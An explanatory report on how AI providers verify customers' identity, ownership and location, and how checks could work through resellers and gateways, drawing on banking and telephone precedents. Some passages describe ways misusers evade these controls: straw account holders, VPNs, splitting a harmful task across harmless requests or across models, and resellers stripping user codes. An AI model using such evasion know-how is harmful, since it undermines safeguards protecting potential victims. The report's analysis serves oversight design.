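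Suppose a French insurer opens a Claude account in its own name, pays for its use, and trains a small model on the answers to sort claims, without asking Anthropic's permission. Under the bill, it may have carried out a "model extraction attack". That would also make it an "entity of concern", because the bill applies that label to any foreign attacker, even one from an allied country. The government would be unlikely to sanction the insurer, but the legal risk would depend on what Anthropic had put in its terms. The critics' definition would exclude the insurer, but it would also exclude a laboratory that copied Claude on a huge scale through accounts in its own name.

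They also object that the government could put companies on the public list based on what AI companies disclose, without independently verified evidence. They want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. But the bill as introduced forbids the State Department from publishing a model owner's confidential information without permission, so Anthropic could supply the evidence against a competitor and keep much of it secret.

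The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill without objection by late July. Reports conflict on whether the full House has passed it. It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still calling for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. If the bill isn't law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Commerce does not need the bill to use the Entity List, but Zhou reports that as of October the department had listed no Chinese model company over distillation.

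Other members of Congress have proposed milder measures. A bipartisan bill would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation attacks, and would bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, October 2026). The guidance might recommend identity checks but would not require them. Senator Adam Schiff has announced a bill on sharing information among developers, which could help them recognise a campaign spread over several companies' models even if they don't know who is behind it.

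### Researchers' proposals

Researchers have been more willing than legislators to recommend identity checks. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a scheme similar to the one Commerce drafted the following year, but theirs applied only to customers who rented large amounts of computing power. Commerce's draft would require cloud companies to verify even a foreigner who rented one small server. The scope differs because Egan and Heim were concerned with the training of powerful models, which takes thousands of chips, while Commerce was concerned with cyberattacks, which may need only one machine.

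Proposals for model access itself are less developed. The Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety advises developers to check users, and *Asymmetry by Design* advises them to vet organisations. To turn this advice into law, a legislator would still have to decide who counts as a customer and how the duties apply when access is sold through a reseller.

A legislator could extend the cloud draft's definition to cover access to a finished model. Gateways would then resemble resellers and have to identify their customers. An app that summarises contracts, by contrast, sells its own product. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to confirm that companies that sell such products are not resellers, and OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it decides which intermediaries need its approval. If the law also made this distinction, the app's developer would be checked but would not have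 to check its users. Otherwise, a student who put a quiz app online might have to verify the identity of every foreign player.

A threshold could exempt the student, but it would be harder to set than one for computing power. Heavy use is a poor test, because distillers spread their requests over thousands of accounts and someone planning a cyberattack might not need many requests. The DeepMind paper's approach, which depends on what the model can do, would exempt the quiz app if it ran on a weak model. It would also exempt a company barred by the provider's ownership rule if that company used the same model.

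## How are identity, ownership and location verified, and who is checked today?

A duty to check customers is only as useful as the evidence used to check them. A passport is good evidence of someone's name and nationality, but it doesn't show where they live or where they were when they sent a prompt. Providers can also use company records, card details, network addresses and several weaker signs.

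### Documents and selfies

In a typical online identity check, the user photographs a passport or identity card, and software looks for signs of tampering. A passport has two lines of machine-readable text that include check digits calculated from the other characters. If a forger changes the date of birth but not its check digit, the two no longer match. The user then takes a selfie. The software compares the face with the photograph on the document and tries to detect whether a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a picture or a recording.

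Passing an identity check means that the document looks genuine and the person holding the phone resembles the document's owner. It doesn't show who will use the account afterwards, so straw account holders can pass.

Anthropic accepts only a physical, unexpired document and rejects scans, screenshots and digital driving licences. In June 2026 it let people take the selfie with a webcam, but its later instructions ask for a phone. Anthropic gives no reason for this, but it may be because a fraudster can easily install software on a computer that passes off a recording as a live webcam feed.

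Remote identity checks sometimes reject genuine users. *A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. One product treated all demographic groups alike but wrongly rejected about 10.5% of genuine users (±4.5 percentage points). Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. Newer products may do better, and real services usually allow several attempts.

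Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, has published an analysis of more than 27 million selfies that it rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, across clients in many industries (Antipov). In 86.2% of cases somebody had shown the camera a fake image or another imitation, and 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated images.

These vendor figures don't show how accurate the checks are, because they leave out the fakes that passed and may include real people whom Persona rejected by mistake. To measure accuracy, an independent tester would have to run known fakes and known genuine users through the checks and count the errors of each kind.

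A genuine document can also fail verification for reasons unrelated to fraud. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system reported a mismatch. The developer changed the account name to match the English name on a passport, but the system did not allow another attempt.

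### Companies and their owners

A provider can look up a company's registration number in an official register and compare the name and address with those on the application. A match shows that the company exists, but not that the applicant works there, since anyone can copy a registration number from a website. Anthropic therefore also asks the applicant for an identity document and sometimes a selfie. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may check registration or tax records, screen the company for risks, and ask for proof that the applicant has authority to act for it.

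Finding out who owns the company is harder because registers differ in what they show. Anyone can search the British register for free to find people who hold more than 25% of a company. Singapore sells a profile that lists a private company's shareholders, but only the authorities can see its separate register of ultimate controllers. The Cayman Islands, where many international groups have holding companies, does not publish shareholders' names.

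Suppose a Singapore firm applies for an account. If its profile lists a Shanghai company as its only shareholder, one search shows the provider that the firm is Chinese-owned. If the shareholder is a Cayman company, the search doesn't show who owns that company, and the provider has to ask the firm for documents. Because the firm chooses which documents to send, ownership checks work best on companies that are not trying to hide anything.

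Anthropic tells applicants to have three organisational details ready: a legal name, an address and a registration number. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent could supply all three truthfully. To enforce its ownership rule, Anthropic would have to look up the parent or ask further questions. It may well do so, but its public instructions don't mention either step.

### Cards and billing addresses

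A bank card links the user to a bank that has probably already checked its customer's identity. The first digits of the card number identify the bank, and therefore usually the country. In 2025 Anthropic told customers whose cards it had declined to check that the billing address matched the card's country of origin.

A payment card shows where the holder has a bank account, but the user may be elsewhere. A student from Chengdu may use a Chinese card in Manchester, and a user in Chengdu may borrow a relative's British card. Anthropic doesn't seem to treat Chinese payment details as proof that a customer is in China. Huxiu's *Claude封号简史* (2026) reports that Claude's payment page had added the Chinese card network UnionPay and let customers choose China as their billing region, although Claude is not available in mainland China.

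Payment details can be more useful for connecting accounts with one another, as they were in the DeepSeek campaign.

### Where a request comes from

Commercial databases match IP addresses to countries. They work well when the user connects directly, but not when the user connects through a virtual private network (VPN). Providers can recognise many commercial VPNs by their addresses, but blocking them all would also shut out people who use a VPN for privacy or because their employer requires it.

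An IP address can mislead even when users aren't trying to hide their location. Mobile companies usually route a roaming customer's data through the home network, so a phone on a British plan often appears to be in Britain when it is in Hong Kong, and a phone on a Chinese plan can appear to be in China when it is in London.

A computer's response time limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows at most 100 km of distance. If a computer answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A long delay is much weaker evidence of location, because a nearby computer with a poor connection can be just as slow.

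Timing can also expose a VPN. If the VPN's server in Singapore answers in 3 milliseconds but the browser behind it takes 45, the user may be far from Singapore. The provider can't tell in which direction, though, and a slow home connection could produce the same gap. The method fails if somebody in Shenzhen remotely controls a computer in Singapore, because the browser is in Singapore. It also doesn't help much with API traffic, because the requests usually come from a server and the delay shows only how far away that server is.

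### Devices and habits

A website can read browser settings such as time zone, language and screen size. Thousands of people may share each setting, but the combination can be rare enough for a provider to recognise a computer when someone uses it again under a new name. This helps to catch someone who opens twenty accounts on one laptop, but is less useful if they switch to a second laptop.

Device settings are weak evidence of location, because a computer set to Chinese could be in Taipei, Toronto or Singapore. Huxiu reports that Chinese users trade theories about which addresses, time zones and languages will keep an account open. One user was at first afraid to write to Claude in any language but English. Anthropic eventually closed the account because its systems classified the user as under 18, so writing in English may have made no difference.

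Providers also look at the timing and content of requests. An account registered in Lisbon that is busy during Beijing office hours and quiet on Chinese public holidays probably has a user in China, but it could belong to a Lisbon programmer who works at night for a client in Taiwan. These patterns can't identify anyone by name. They are better evidence of resale or distillation than of location, because a hundred people sharing an account rarely behave like one person.

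### One person, four facts

Who a person is, what nationality they have, where they live and where their request comes from are separate facts. Anthropic's regional rule covers location and company ownership, but Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) notes that the rule does not mention nationality or citizenship.

The table applies Anthropic's rules to three invented users.

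| | Chinese citizen living in London | British traveller in Hong Kong | Singapore company with a Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Passport and selfie | Passport and selfie | Registration number and the applicant's passport |
| Nationality | Chinese | British | Staff may have any nationality |
| Home | London | Leeds | Singapore, with a parent in Hangzhou |
| Source of requests | London | Hong Kong | Singapore |
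| May use Claude? | Yes, unless she works for a barred company | Not while he is in Hong Kong | No |
| Most useful evidence | Proof of a British address, and her employer | Network address | Ownership records |

The woman in London can prove who she is with a Chinese passport, but it doesn't show that she lives in Britain. A British driving licence would be better because it has her address on it. A residence permit would also help, and OpenAI accepts them. But Britain has largely replaced its permit cards with online records, and both companies refuse digital documents. OpenAI also requires the document to come from a country or territory on its list. If China is not on that list, OpenAI would reject her passport but accept her driving licence.

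Meduza reports that a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country, said Anthropic closed his account immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport. If the passport alone led to the ban, Anthropic was treating nationality as proof of residence, which its rules don't support. But its letter to another banned user, in Georgia, cited "a large number of signals" that staff had reviewed, so the passport may have been only part of the evidence.

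The consumer version of Claude was open only to customers "physically located" in supported regions, according to a 2025 help page from Anthropic, and Antipov notes that Hong Kong is missing from the company's list. A traveller from Leeds would therefore be ineligible while in Hong Kong, even if his passport, home and bank card were all British. His IP address would reveal his location on hotel Wi-Fi, but he may appear to be in Britain when using his British mobile connection.

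If Anthropic noticed that a customer visiting Hong Kong was using an address there and asked for his passport, it would learn nothing relevant. Blocking his requests until he leaves would make more sense. Opening a new account during the trip would be riskier for him, because in June 2026 Anthropic listed "Account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for banning people after verification.

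Every location check correctly places the Singapore company in Singapore, but only the ownership records show its connection to Hangzhou. Its staff are in Singapore, its card is from a Singapore bank, and the employee who applies may be Singaporean.

### When most customers are eligible

Even an accurate check can reject many honest people if few customers are ineligible. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 2% are ineligible. Its check catches 90% of the ineligible accounts and wrongly fails 1% of the others. (These numbers are invented.)

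| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Eligible | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

The check wrongly rejects only 1% of eligible accounts, but those 9,800 accounts make up 35% of its 27,800 rejections. If it failed 10.5% of eligible users, as the product in the 2024 test did, it would wrongly reject 102,900 accounts, nearly six for every ineligible one it caught. Many of those users would pass on a second attempt.

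The provider can reduce wrongful rejections by checking only accounts that already look suspicious. Suppose it picks out 50,000 accounts, of which 15,000 are ineligible. The same check catches 13,500 of those and wrongly rejects 1% of the other 35,000, which is 350 accounts. But it doesn't examine the remaining 5,000 ineligible accounts, so the number missed rises from 2,000 to 6,500. A provider that mainly fears losing customers will prefer the targeted check, but if a single missed account could do serious damage, it may have to check everybody.

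The ineligible users who pass the check are unlikely to be typical. Someone who enters a false name will probably fail, but a straw account holder can present their own face and a genuine passport. Repeating the same check would therefore catch few of the people it missed.

Published ban figures are not enough to calculate the real error rates. Huxiu reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 0.4% of the bans and 11% of the appeals. The bans were for many different reasons, and spammers with many accounts have little reason to appeal the loss of one. Some people banned by mistake will also not have appealed, so the share of wrongful bans could be well above 0.4%. The 11% covers only people who chose to appeal.

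### Who has to show a passport?

Anthropic began its identity checks in April 2026, according to EconoTimes. The company may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during what it calls routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. Unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can also lead to a check, EconoTimes reports.

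Anthropic's identity-check programme seems to have grown in stages. In June, PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) described Anthropic as preparing to check some consumers. Anthropic's instructions that month covered only individuals, and it has since added a procedure for organisations. By 12 November it had not published how many people it had checked, so outsiders can't tell how common passport requests are.

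Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported in April 2025 that organisations could get access to OpenAI's advanced models by submitting a government-issued document from a supported country. OpenAI now has separate checks for businesses and individuals, and some products require both. Advertisers need only the business check.

Each person can verify only one OpenAI account or organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who tries to verify more. This hinders relays, because an operator who wants a hundred verified accounts needs a hundred people or a hundred convincing fake identities. It also inconveniences consultants who legitimately manage accounts for several clients.

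Failing OpenAI's organisation check generally has mild consequences because customers keep the access they already had, although staff can't override the result. OpenAI also runs a stricter check. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company occasionally asks for identification to confirm that someone is eligible to use its services at all, and it makes no exceptions.

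Both companies check only the account holder or its representative, so people who use their models through other firms' apps will rarely see these requests.

### Stronger checks for stronger capabilities

Some customers have to prove more than their identity. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for people who do security work. OpenAI announced a special access programme for life-science research alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. It was meant to give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of the model. Under OpenAI's current instructions, a verified organisation may still need a separate review before it can join a programme, and may have to specify which staff will have access.

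A reviewer for such a programme can ask for documents that it would be unreasonable to require from someone who wants help with a cover letter. A security tester could supply the contract in which a bank authorised an attack on its own systems, and a biologist could supply a letter from the university's biosafety committee. The reviewer can telephone the bank or the committee to confirm that the document is real.

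These programmes are a form of tiered access, in which a provider asks for stronger proof only for more dangerous capabilities or heavier use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends testing each model for dangerous capabilities and adding protections only if the model has them. The developer could then limit those capabilities to vetted groups and particular uses. It could also restrict a user who repeatedly sets off its safety monitors, even one who passed the original check.

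Tiered access greatly reduces the number of people a provider has to examine. Suppose 10,000 of the million customers in the earlier example want the restricted capability, and a proper review takes two hours. The provider would need about 11 full-time reviewers for a year, compared with about 1,100 to review all million customers. At the same 1% error rate, it would wrongly reject at most 100 applicants instead of 9,800, and those 100 could still use the ordinary model.

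However, the provider has to decide in advance which requests are dangerous, and a dangerous task may consist of harmless requests. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network could ask an ordinary model to explain a published software flaw, write a script that tests whether a list of web addresses responds, and draft a polite email reminding staff to update their passwords. The hospital's own IT department might make the same requests. None of them requires the restricted capability, so the user never has to apply for it.

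An attacker can also divide the work between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a powerful model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that does not. The powerful model's provider would have seen only the harmless parts. The combination produced harmful results, such as hacking scripts, far more often than either model did alone.

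A monitor could detect the hospital attack only by examining the three requests together, which is hard if they come from three accounts. The provider could instead require a passport from anyone who makes any of these kinds of request, but programmers routinely test web addresses and ask about software flaws, so it would have to check a large share of its customers.

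## How could checks work across a chain of intermediaries?

Suppose Marta uses an app that summarises contracts, and she asks it how to get past the login page of a named bank. The app's developer sends her request to a reseller's server, the reseller forwards it to Amazon Bedrock, and Bedrock runs Claude. Anthropic would like to know whether the bank hired her to test its defences, but only the developer deals with her directly.

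Anthropic could check Marta itself, or it could accept a check that the developer has made. It could require each company by contract to check the next one, and audit the results. The developer could attach a code to her requests. Anthropic and Amazon could also warn each other about suspicious accounts. The table shows what each company would learn about her under these five designs. Amazon would receive her prompts under all five, because it runs the model.

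| Design | Developer learns | Reseller learns | Amazon learns | Anthropic learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic checks Marta | That she passed | That she passed | That she passed | Her name and document details |
| Anthropic relies on the developer's check | Her name and document details | Nothing new | Nothing new | Her name, and copies of her documents on request |
| Contracts and audits | Her name and document details | Who the developer is | Who the reseller is | What the auditor finds |
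| Code on each request | Her app account and her code | Her code | Her code | Her code, if Amazon passes it on |
| Shared warnings | Her app account | Who the developer is | The reseller's pattern of traffic | That Amazon suspects the reseller's account |

### Anthropic checks everyone

In the first design, the app sends Marta to a page run by Anthropic, where she shows her passport. Anthropic then gives the app a token, a piece of data to attach to her later requests. No other company takes part in the check, so Anthropic is responsible if it goes wrong.

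The token is the weak point because the developer holds it and could attach it to a stranger's requests, which would all reach Anthropic under Marta's name. Marta's phone could instead keep a secret key and sign each request with it, so that the developer could not produce valid requests without her. A straw account holder could still approve requests for somebody else, but doing so thousands of times a day would be tedious.

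The larger objection to direct checks is the number of people they would cover. Everyone who called PayPal's automated voice line about a refund, for example, would first have to show a passport to an AI company. No large provider does anything like this today. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) quotes an analyst who pointed out that the check OpenAI introduced that year verified organisations rather than their individual users. Direct checks are more realistic for a dangerous capability that few people need.

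### Accepting another company's check

Banks call the second design "reliance". The international standard, set out in CFATF's *Recommendation 17*, lets a bank rely on another firm to identify a customer, find the beneficial owners and establish the purpose of the account. (CFATF is the Caribbean counterpart of the Financial Action Task Force.) The bank must obtain this information immediately and make sure it can get copies of the documents. It remains ultimately responsible for the checks and must monitor the account itself.

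American rules on identity checks are more lenient. A bank may rely on another regulated institution's checks if doing so is reasonable and that institution certifies every year that it has an anti-money-laundering programme. Regulators then do not hold the bank responsible for the other institution's mistakes.

Under either version, the developer would check Marta's passport and send her name to Anthropic. If the passport was forged, Anthropic would be responsible under the international rule but probably not under the American one. The American rule makes relying on developers' checks more attractive, but it gives Anthropic less reason to avoid careless developers.

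AI companies lack two things that make reliance work for banks. First, Better Regulation's guidance *Using another bank, financial institution or third party* (2020) describes banks as relying on firms already supervised for money laundering, but nobody supervises a contract app's identity checks. Second, a bank can see the transactions it has to monitor. On Bedrock, Amazon usually has the prompts, so the developer would identify Marta, Amazon would monitor what she did, and Anthropic would be responsible for work it could not see.

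Relying on intermediaries' checks would suit some intermediaries better than others. An insurer with 40,000 employees has already checked their identities to hire and pay them, so it could vouch for them at little extra cost. A new app with two founders and a sign-up page has no such records.

### Banks that serve other banks

A reseller's account closely resembles an account in correspondent banking. A small bank in Estonia can't easily hold dollars in New York, so it opens an account with an American bank and sends its customers' dollar payments through it. The American bank, called the correspondent, sees the payments but usually doesn't know the people behind them.

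International standards require a correspondent bank to investigate the foreign bank it serves, assess its controls and get a senior manager to approve the relationship, but not to check each of the foreign bank's customers. If those customers can use the account directly, the correspondent must also satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked them and can supply their details on request. A gateway resembles this second arrangement because its users send prompts directly through its account.

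American law also lets the Treasury or the Justice Department demand records from a foreign bank about its correspondent account. If the foreign bank neither complies nor contests the demand, the government can order the correspondent bank to close the account within ten business days.

These rules have failed badly at least twice. Danske Bank pleaded guilty in 2022 after its Estonian branch moved about $160 billion through American banks for high-risk customers. The American banks had asked about the branch's customers and controls, as the rules required, but Danske gave them false answers, according to the Justice Department.

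HSBC's American bank failed in a different way, because it didn't look closely enough at a company in its own group. It put Mexico in its lowest risk category, so it failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC Mexico. The Justice Department found that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank, and HSBC paid about $1.9 billion in 2012.

The authorities eventually found the problem in both cases, so these cases don't show how often the rules work. But they suggest that Anthropic should not rely entirely on a reseller's description of its own checks. They also help explain why large banks have closed many correspondent accounts. The Bank for International Settlements counted about 20% fewer active correspondents in 2018 than in 2011. If a provider faced heavy penalties for its resellers' mistakes, it might likewise drop its small resellers.

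### Contracts that pass the rules down

Providers already use flow-down clauses more than any other design. The customer contract of the software reseller Carahsoft repeats Anthropic's wording, including the customer's duty to help verify its identity.

An intermediary's contract can hold customers to an outdated version of the provider's rules. Carahsoft's contract attaches Anthropic's terms to each order and appears to freeze them as of the order's start date. Anthropic's October wording on ownership might therefore not bind a customer that ordered in September 2026 until the customer renewed.

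Anthropic has made its terms stricter. It previously asked customers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users followed its policy, both in an older set of terms for Bedrock and in its terms for Google Cloud (Anthropic, 2024). Its current commercial terms apply the rules to both customers and users.

These terms also determine who pays if a user does damage. Suppose Marta breaks into the bank and the bank sues Anthropic. Anthropic requires its customer to defend it against claims over users who broke the usage policy, and to pay any judgment, without the usual cap on damages. If every contract in the chain had the same clause, the app's developer would ultimately pay, and so would have a strong reason to know who Marta was.

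A small developer may not have the money to pay. The clause also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law, so it may not cover a sanctions penalty, which Anthropic could incur simply by serving someone it was barred from serving.

Anthropic also chooses which companies can resell its models. Chen's *Amazon Bedrock Now Available for Partner Resale* announced that Amazon's partners could resell Bedrock, and noted in a footnote that limits applied to Anthropic's models. Opti9, an approved reseller, says that Anthropic put partners through a "separate and rigorous approval process", but Opti9 was advertising its own approval and did not say what Anthropic examined.

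Approving one reseller can allow many others to sell the model. The distributor Westcon-Comstor sells to dealers, and its *Bringing Anthropic's Claude to the channel through AWS* tells them they can now offer Claude to their own customers. Marta's developer might therefore buy from a dealer, which buys from a distributor, which buys from Amazon. Neither company says publicly whether Anthropic examines each dealer.

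One form does reach the account holder. According to AWS's *Model access*, customers must describe their intended use and give a website before they use Anthropic's models on Bedrock. Amazon grants access as soon as they submit the form, so no one has to review it first. Other accounts in the same AWS organisation inherit the form. If a reseller keeps its customers' accounts inside its own organisation, as AWS resellers often do, a single description could cover all of them.

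### What an audit can find

Anthropic's public terms let it ask customers for information but do not expressly let it inspect their records. Its contracts with approved resellers might allow inspection. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* covers a wider group of business partners and does not itself permit resale. It requires partners to complete compliance certifications when Anthropic reasonably asks, as part of its checks against bribery, and to report any government investigation that involves sanctions or export controls. A certification is cheaper than an audit but relies on the partner to tell the truth.

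An auditor can check a sample of a reseller's customer files instead of reading them all. Suppose 1% of the customers are unverified and the auditor picks 300 at random. Each one has a 99% chance of being verified, so the chance that all 300 are verified is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The audit therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one unverified customer.

The sample works slightly better when the reseller has few customers. Cloudvisor, an authorised reseller of Claude, says it has supported more than 2,000 startups. If a reseller had exactly 2,000 customers, 1% would be 20 customers. A sample of 300 would cover 15% of the list and have about a 96% chance of including at least one of those 20.

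On average, though, the auditor would find only three of them. The other 17 would remain unless the discovery led to a full review. Sampling is a good way to learn whether a reseller follows its procedures, but a poor way to find one particular customer. If a single barred company is among the 2,000, there is an 85% chance that the auditor never opens its file.

All these figures assume that the auditor chooses the records. If the reseller chooses them, it can hand over 300 good files of its 1,980, and the audit will find no problems even if half of the rest are empty. The auditor would learn only that the reseller has at least 300 good files.

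It is better for an auditor to start from records that the reseller doesn't control, because the reseller could leave customers off its own list. If Amazon bills 2,000 accounts through the reseller and the list has only 1,950 names, the auditor knows that 50 are missing. This comparison fails when the reseller sends all its customers' requests through one account. Even an honest, complete list can include people who hold accounts on someone else's behalf, and their files would look perfect.

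No law requires Anthropic to drop a reseller that fails an audit, although the dormant 2024 cloud proposal would have put a similar duty on cloud companies.

### A code on every request

A pass-through identifier requires less paperwork. When Marta signs up, the app creates a code for her and attaches it to all her requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests making the code by hashing the user's username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string of characters and is hard to reverse.

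According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, when a user causes trouble, OpenAI may first delay an answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks the user's code, which it currently has no way to unblock. The developer must then stop the same person from opening a new account. Codes do not carry over automatically between OpenAI's interfaces, so a developer has to send the same one to each.

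OpenAI recommends these codes but doesn't require them, though developers have a self-interested reason to use them. In its rules for models with strong cybersecurity skills, OpenAI warns that a whole organisation may lose access over suspicious traffic if it doesn't send codes. A developer on Google's forum made the same point in *Feature request*, asking Google to add a user code to its live voice service because one bad caller put the whole project at risk.

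In Marta's case, Amazon or Anthropic could block her code without knowing her name. To learn it, they would have to ask the reseller, who would ask the developer. The developer remains responsible for everything on its account, because the code limits who loses access but does not change the contract.

Gateways handle the codes differently. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that passes the same code to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including when Amazon Bedrock runs an OpenAI or Anthropic model. LLM Gateway sends no code to Bedrock, but Vercel's example suggests that it probably could.

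Another gateway, OpenRouter, mixes the app's code into a hash of its own and never forwards the original, according to its *User Tracking*. This protects users, but a ban at OpenRouter probably won't apply at Vercel. If an app sends OpenRouter no code, its users share one identity, and a block on one of them can affect all of them.

Codes can also fail by accident. In *AI Gateway*, a bug report, a Vercel customer describes software that produced codes longer than OpenAI's 64-character limit, which led OpenAI to reject the requests. The gateway then resent them under its own account and reported success, so the customer didn't notice the problem. OpenAI would have seen the requests as coming from Vercel's account rather than the customer's.

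### Why it works inside one company

PayPal has shown that a company can trace requests to individual people, even through a gateway that handles millions of requests a day. In tests, the core checks added a median of 4 milliseconds to each request, so speed is not a serious obstacle.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes how the gateway identifies an employee who reaches it through another internal tool. The employee signs in through PayPal's central login system, which issues a signed statement of who they are. A separate service checks the signature and turns the statement into a short-lived token that names both the employee and the tool. The gateway checks the token before forwarding the request. The tool can't put a different name on the token because the login system identifies the user.

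PayPal's gateway at first kept the records in a queue in memory, and they disappeared when the queue filled up or a user disconnected early. The company now writes them to a log that includes interrupted and blocked requests. The gateway generates a number for each request, so users cannot disguise one request as another.

All of this depends on PayPal controlling every step. It hired the employees, runs the login system, owns the gateway and can discipline anyone who misuses it. It also wants accurate records because it uses them to divide the bill between departments.

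Marta's chain has none of these advantages. The developer decides what counts as signing in, creates the codes and keeps the only record of what they mean. Amazon can't check any of it. The developer might also prefer not to know that its best customer is a barred company, and it could hide that customer behind many codes.

Fingerprint tests confirm that some intermediaries misreport what they sell. In *KBF* (2026), seven of 28 resold endpoints did not match the advertised model, and most of those seven were advertised as expensive Claude models. A buyer can run such a test from outside, but there is no similar test for whether a user code such as "user_48213" belongs to one person.

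Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about controls on the use of AI models in general. Most of the twenty controls Ansari assessed have working technology behind them, but they are ready for use only if the company deploying the model cooperates. None was adequate against a deployer with the skills and resources of a state.

Using PayPal's method between companies would require somebody other than the developer to vouch for Marta. A bank or a government identity service could sign a statement that the developer cannot alter, perhaps without revealing her name. The developer could still lie about which request she had made, unless her own device signed the request.

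### Payments that carry a name

An American banking rule from the 1990s, known as the travel rule, requires a bank that sends $3,000 or more for a customer to include the customer's name, address and account number. Each bank along the way must pass these details on. If Marta's request were a bank transfer, Amazon would receive her name instead of a code and could compare it with a sanctions list.

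Lloyds, a British bank, agreed in 2009 to forfeit $350 million for stripping customers' names from payments linked to Iran and Sudan so that American banks would not block them. Other large European banks later admitted to similar practices. These intermediaries had a motive to withhold information, since they might have lost the business if they had passed it on.

Banks also found that when two of them settled a customer's payment through a third, the message to the third bank often did not mention the customer. In 2009 the banking network SWIFT introduced a message format with room for the customer's details. The new format made honest banks' messages more complete, but it could not stop a dishonest bank from entering a false name.

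Like a bank that strips names, a reseller has a motive to remove or replace codes that a provider has blocked. The reseller takes less risk, because the bank can face prosecution while the reseller would mostly risk losing its contract.

### Calls that carry a signature

American telephone companies have tried something closer to a pass-through identifier. A scam call may pass through several carriers' networks before it reaches the victim, and each carrier may know only which company passed it the call.

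Since 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required every phone carrier to take reasonable and effective steps to ensure that the companies handing it calls directly don't use it to carry illegal calls in bulk. Carriers must also register in a public database and describe their precautions. If the FCC removes a carrier from the database, the others must stop accepting its calls. The FCC removed more than 1,200 carriers in August 2025.

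Carriers with internet-based networks must also sign calls. The caller's carrier attaches a digital signature and one of three ratings. An A means the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right. A C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The last carrier checks the signature to see whether anybody changed the number on the way and which carrier signed the call.

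The signature is only as reliable as the carrier that makes it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo Telecom had given the calls an A, the highest rating, even though they displayed the number of a local political figure who had nothing to do with them. Lingo paid $1 million to settle the case. Investigators could still quickly see which company had vouched for the calls.

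Signatures also get lost because older telephone equipment can't carry them. TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software, found in 2024 that only about 40% of the calls it sampled still had a signature when they arrived.

It is hard to tell how much the rules have reduced scam calls. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024, but its count includes welcome calls such as appointment reminders. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission fell from 3.4 million to 1.1 million over roughly the same period. That is encouraging, but scammers may have moved to text messages and some people may have given up complaining.

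AI companies could adopt the same ratings. A developer could mark Marta's code to show whether it had checked her passport, confirmed only her email address or done nothing. Amazon could then refuse the bank-login request unless the code had the highest rating. A false rating would also be easier to punish than a missing one, because it would be a specific claim that an auditor could test.

The FCC's power to cut off a carrier would be harder to copy. A carrier that the FCC removes loses access to almost the whole American network, but a gateway that OpenAI refuses to approve can still sell Claude or Gemini.

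### Following a request backwards

When a scam call does get through, an industry group traces it. The group asks the last carrier which carrier passed it the call, then asks that one the same question, and continues until it reaches the source. Carriers must answer within 24 hours. Each carrier reveals only who passed it that one call, so none has to give the others its customer list.

A similar method could work for AI. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) considers a case where an AI agent, a program that uses a model to act by itself, causes trouble on a website. The victim can see what the agent does but not whose account it uses, while the model's vendor can see accounts and prompts but not what the agent does outside the vendor's systems. To find the account, an authority places some distinctive text where the agent will read it. The agent passes the text to the model, and the vendor searches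 its logs for that text within a short period.

If Marta had set an agent to attack the bank, the bank could hide such text on its login page. Amazon would find the text in a request from the reseller's account, the reseller would find it in a request from the developer's account, and the developer would identify Marta. The trace would stop at the first company that kept no prompts. It would also fail if the agent summarised or filtered the page before sending it to the model.

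Traces are useful after an attack has started. To stop one earlier, companies would have to share warnings. Amazon might tell Anthropic that an account showed signs of distillation, and supply the account's payment-card fingerprint, its network addresses and the timing of its requests. Anthropic could then look for the same signs among its own customers. This would help detect a campaign that a rival splits between Claude's sales channels, because neither company would need to see all of it.

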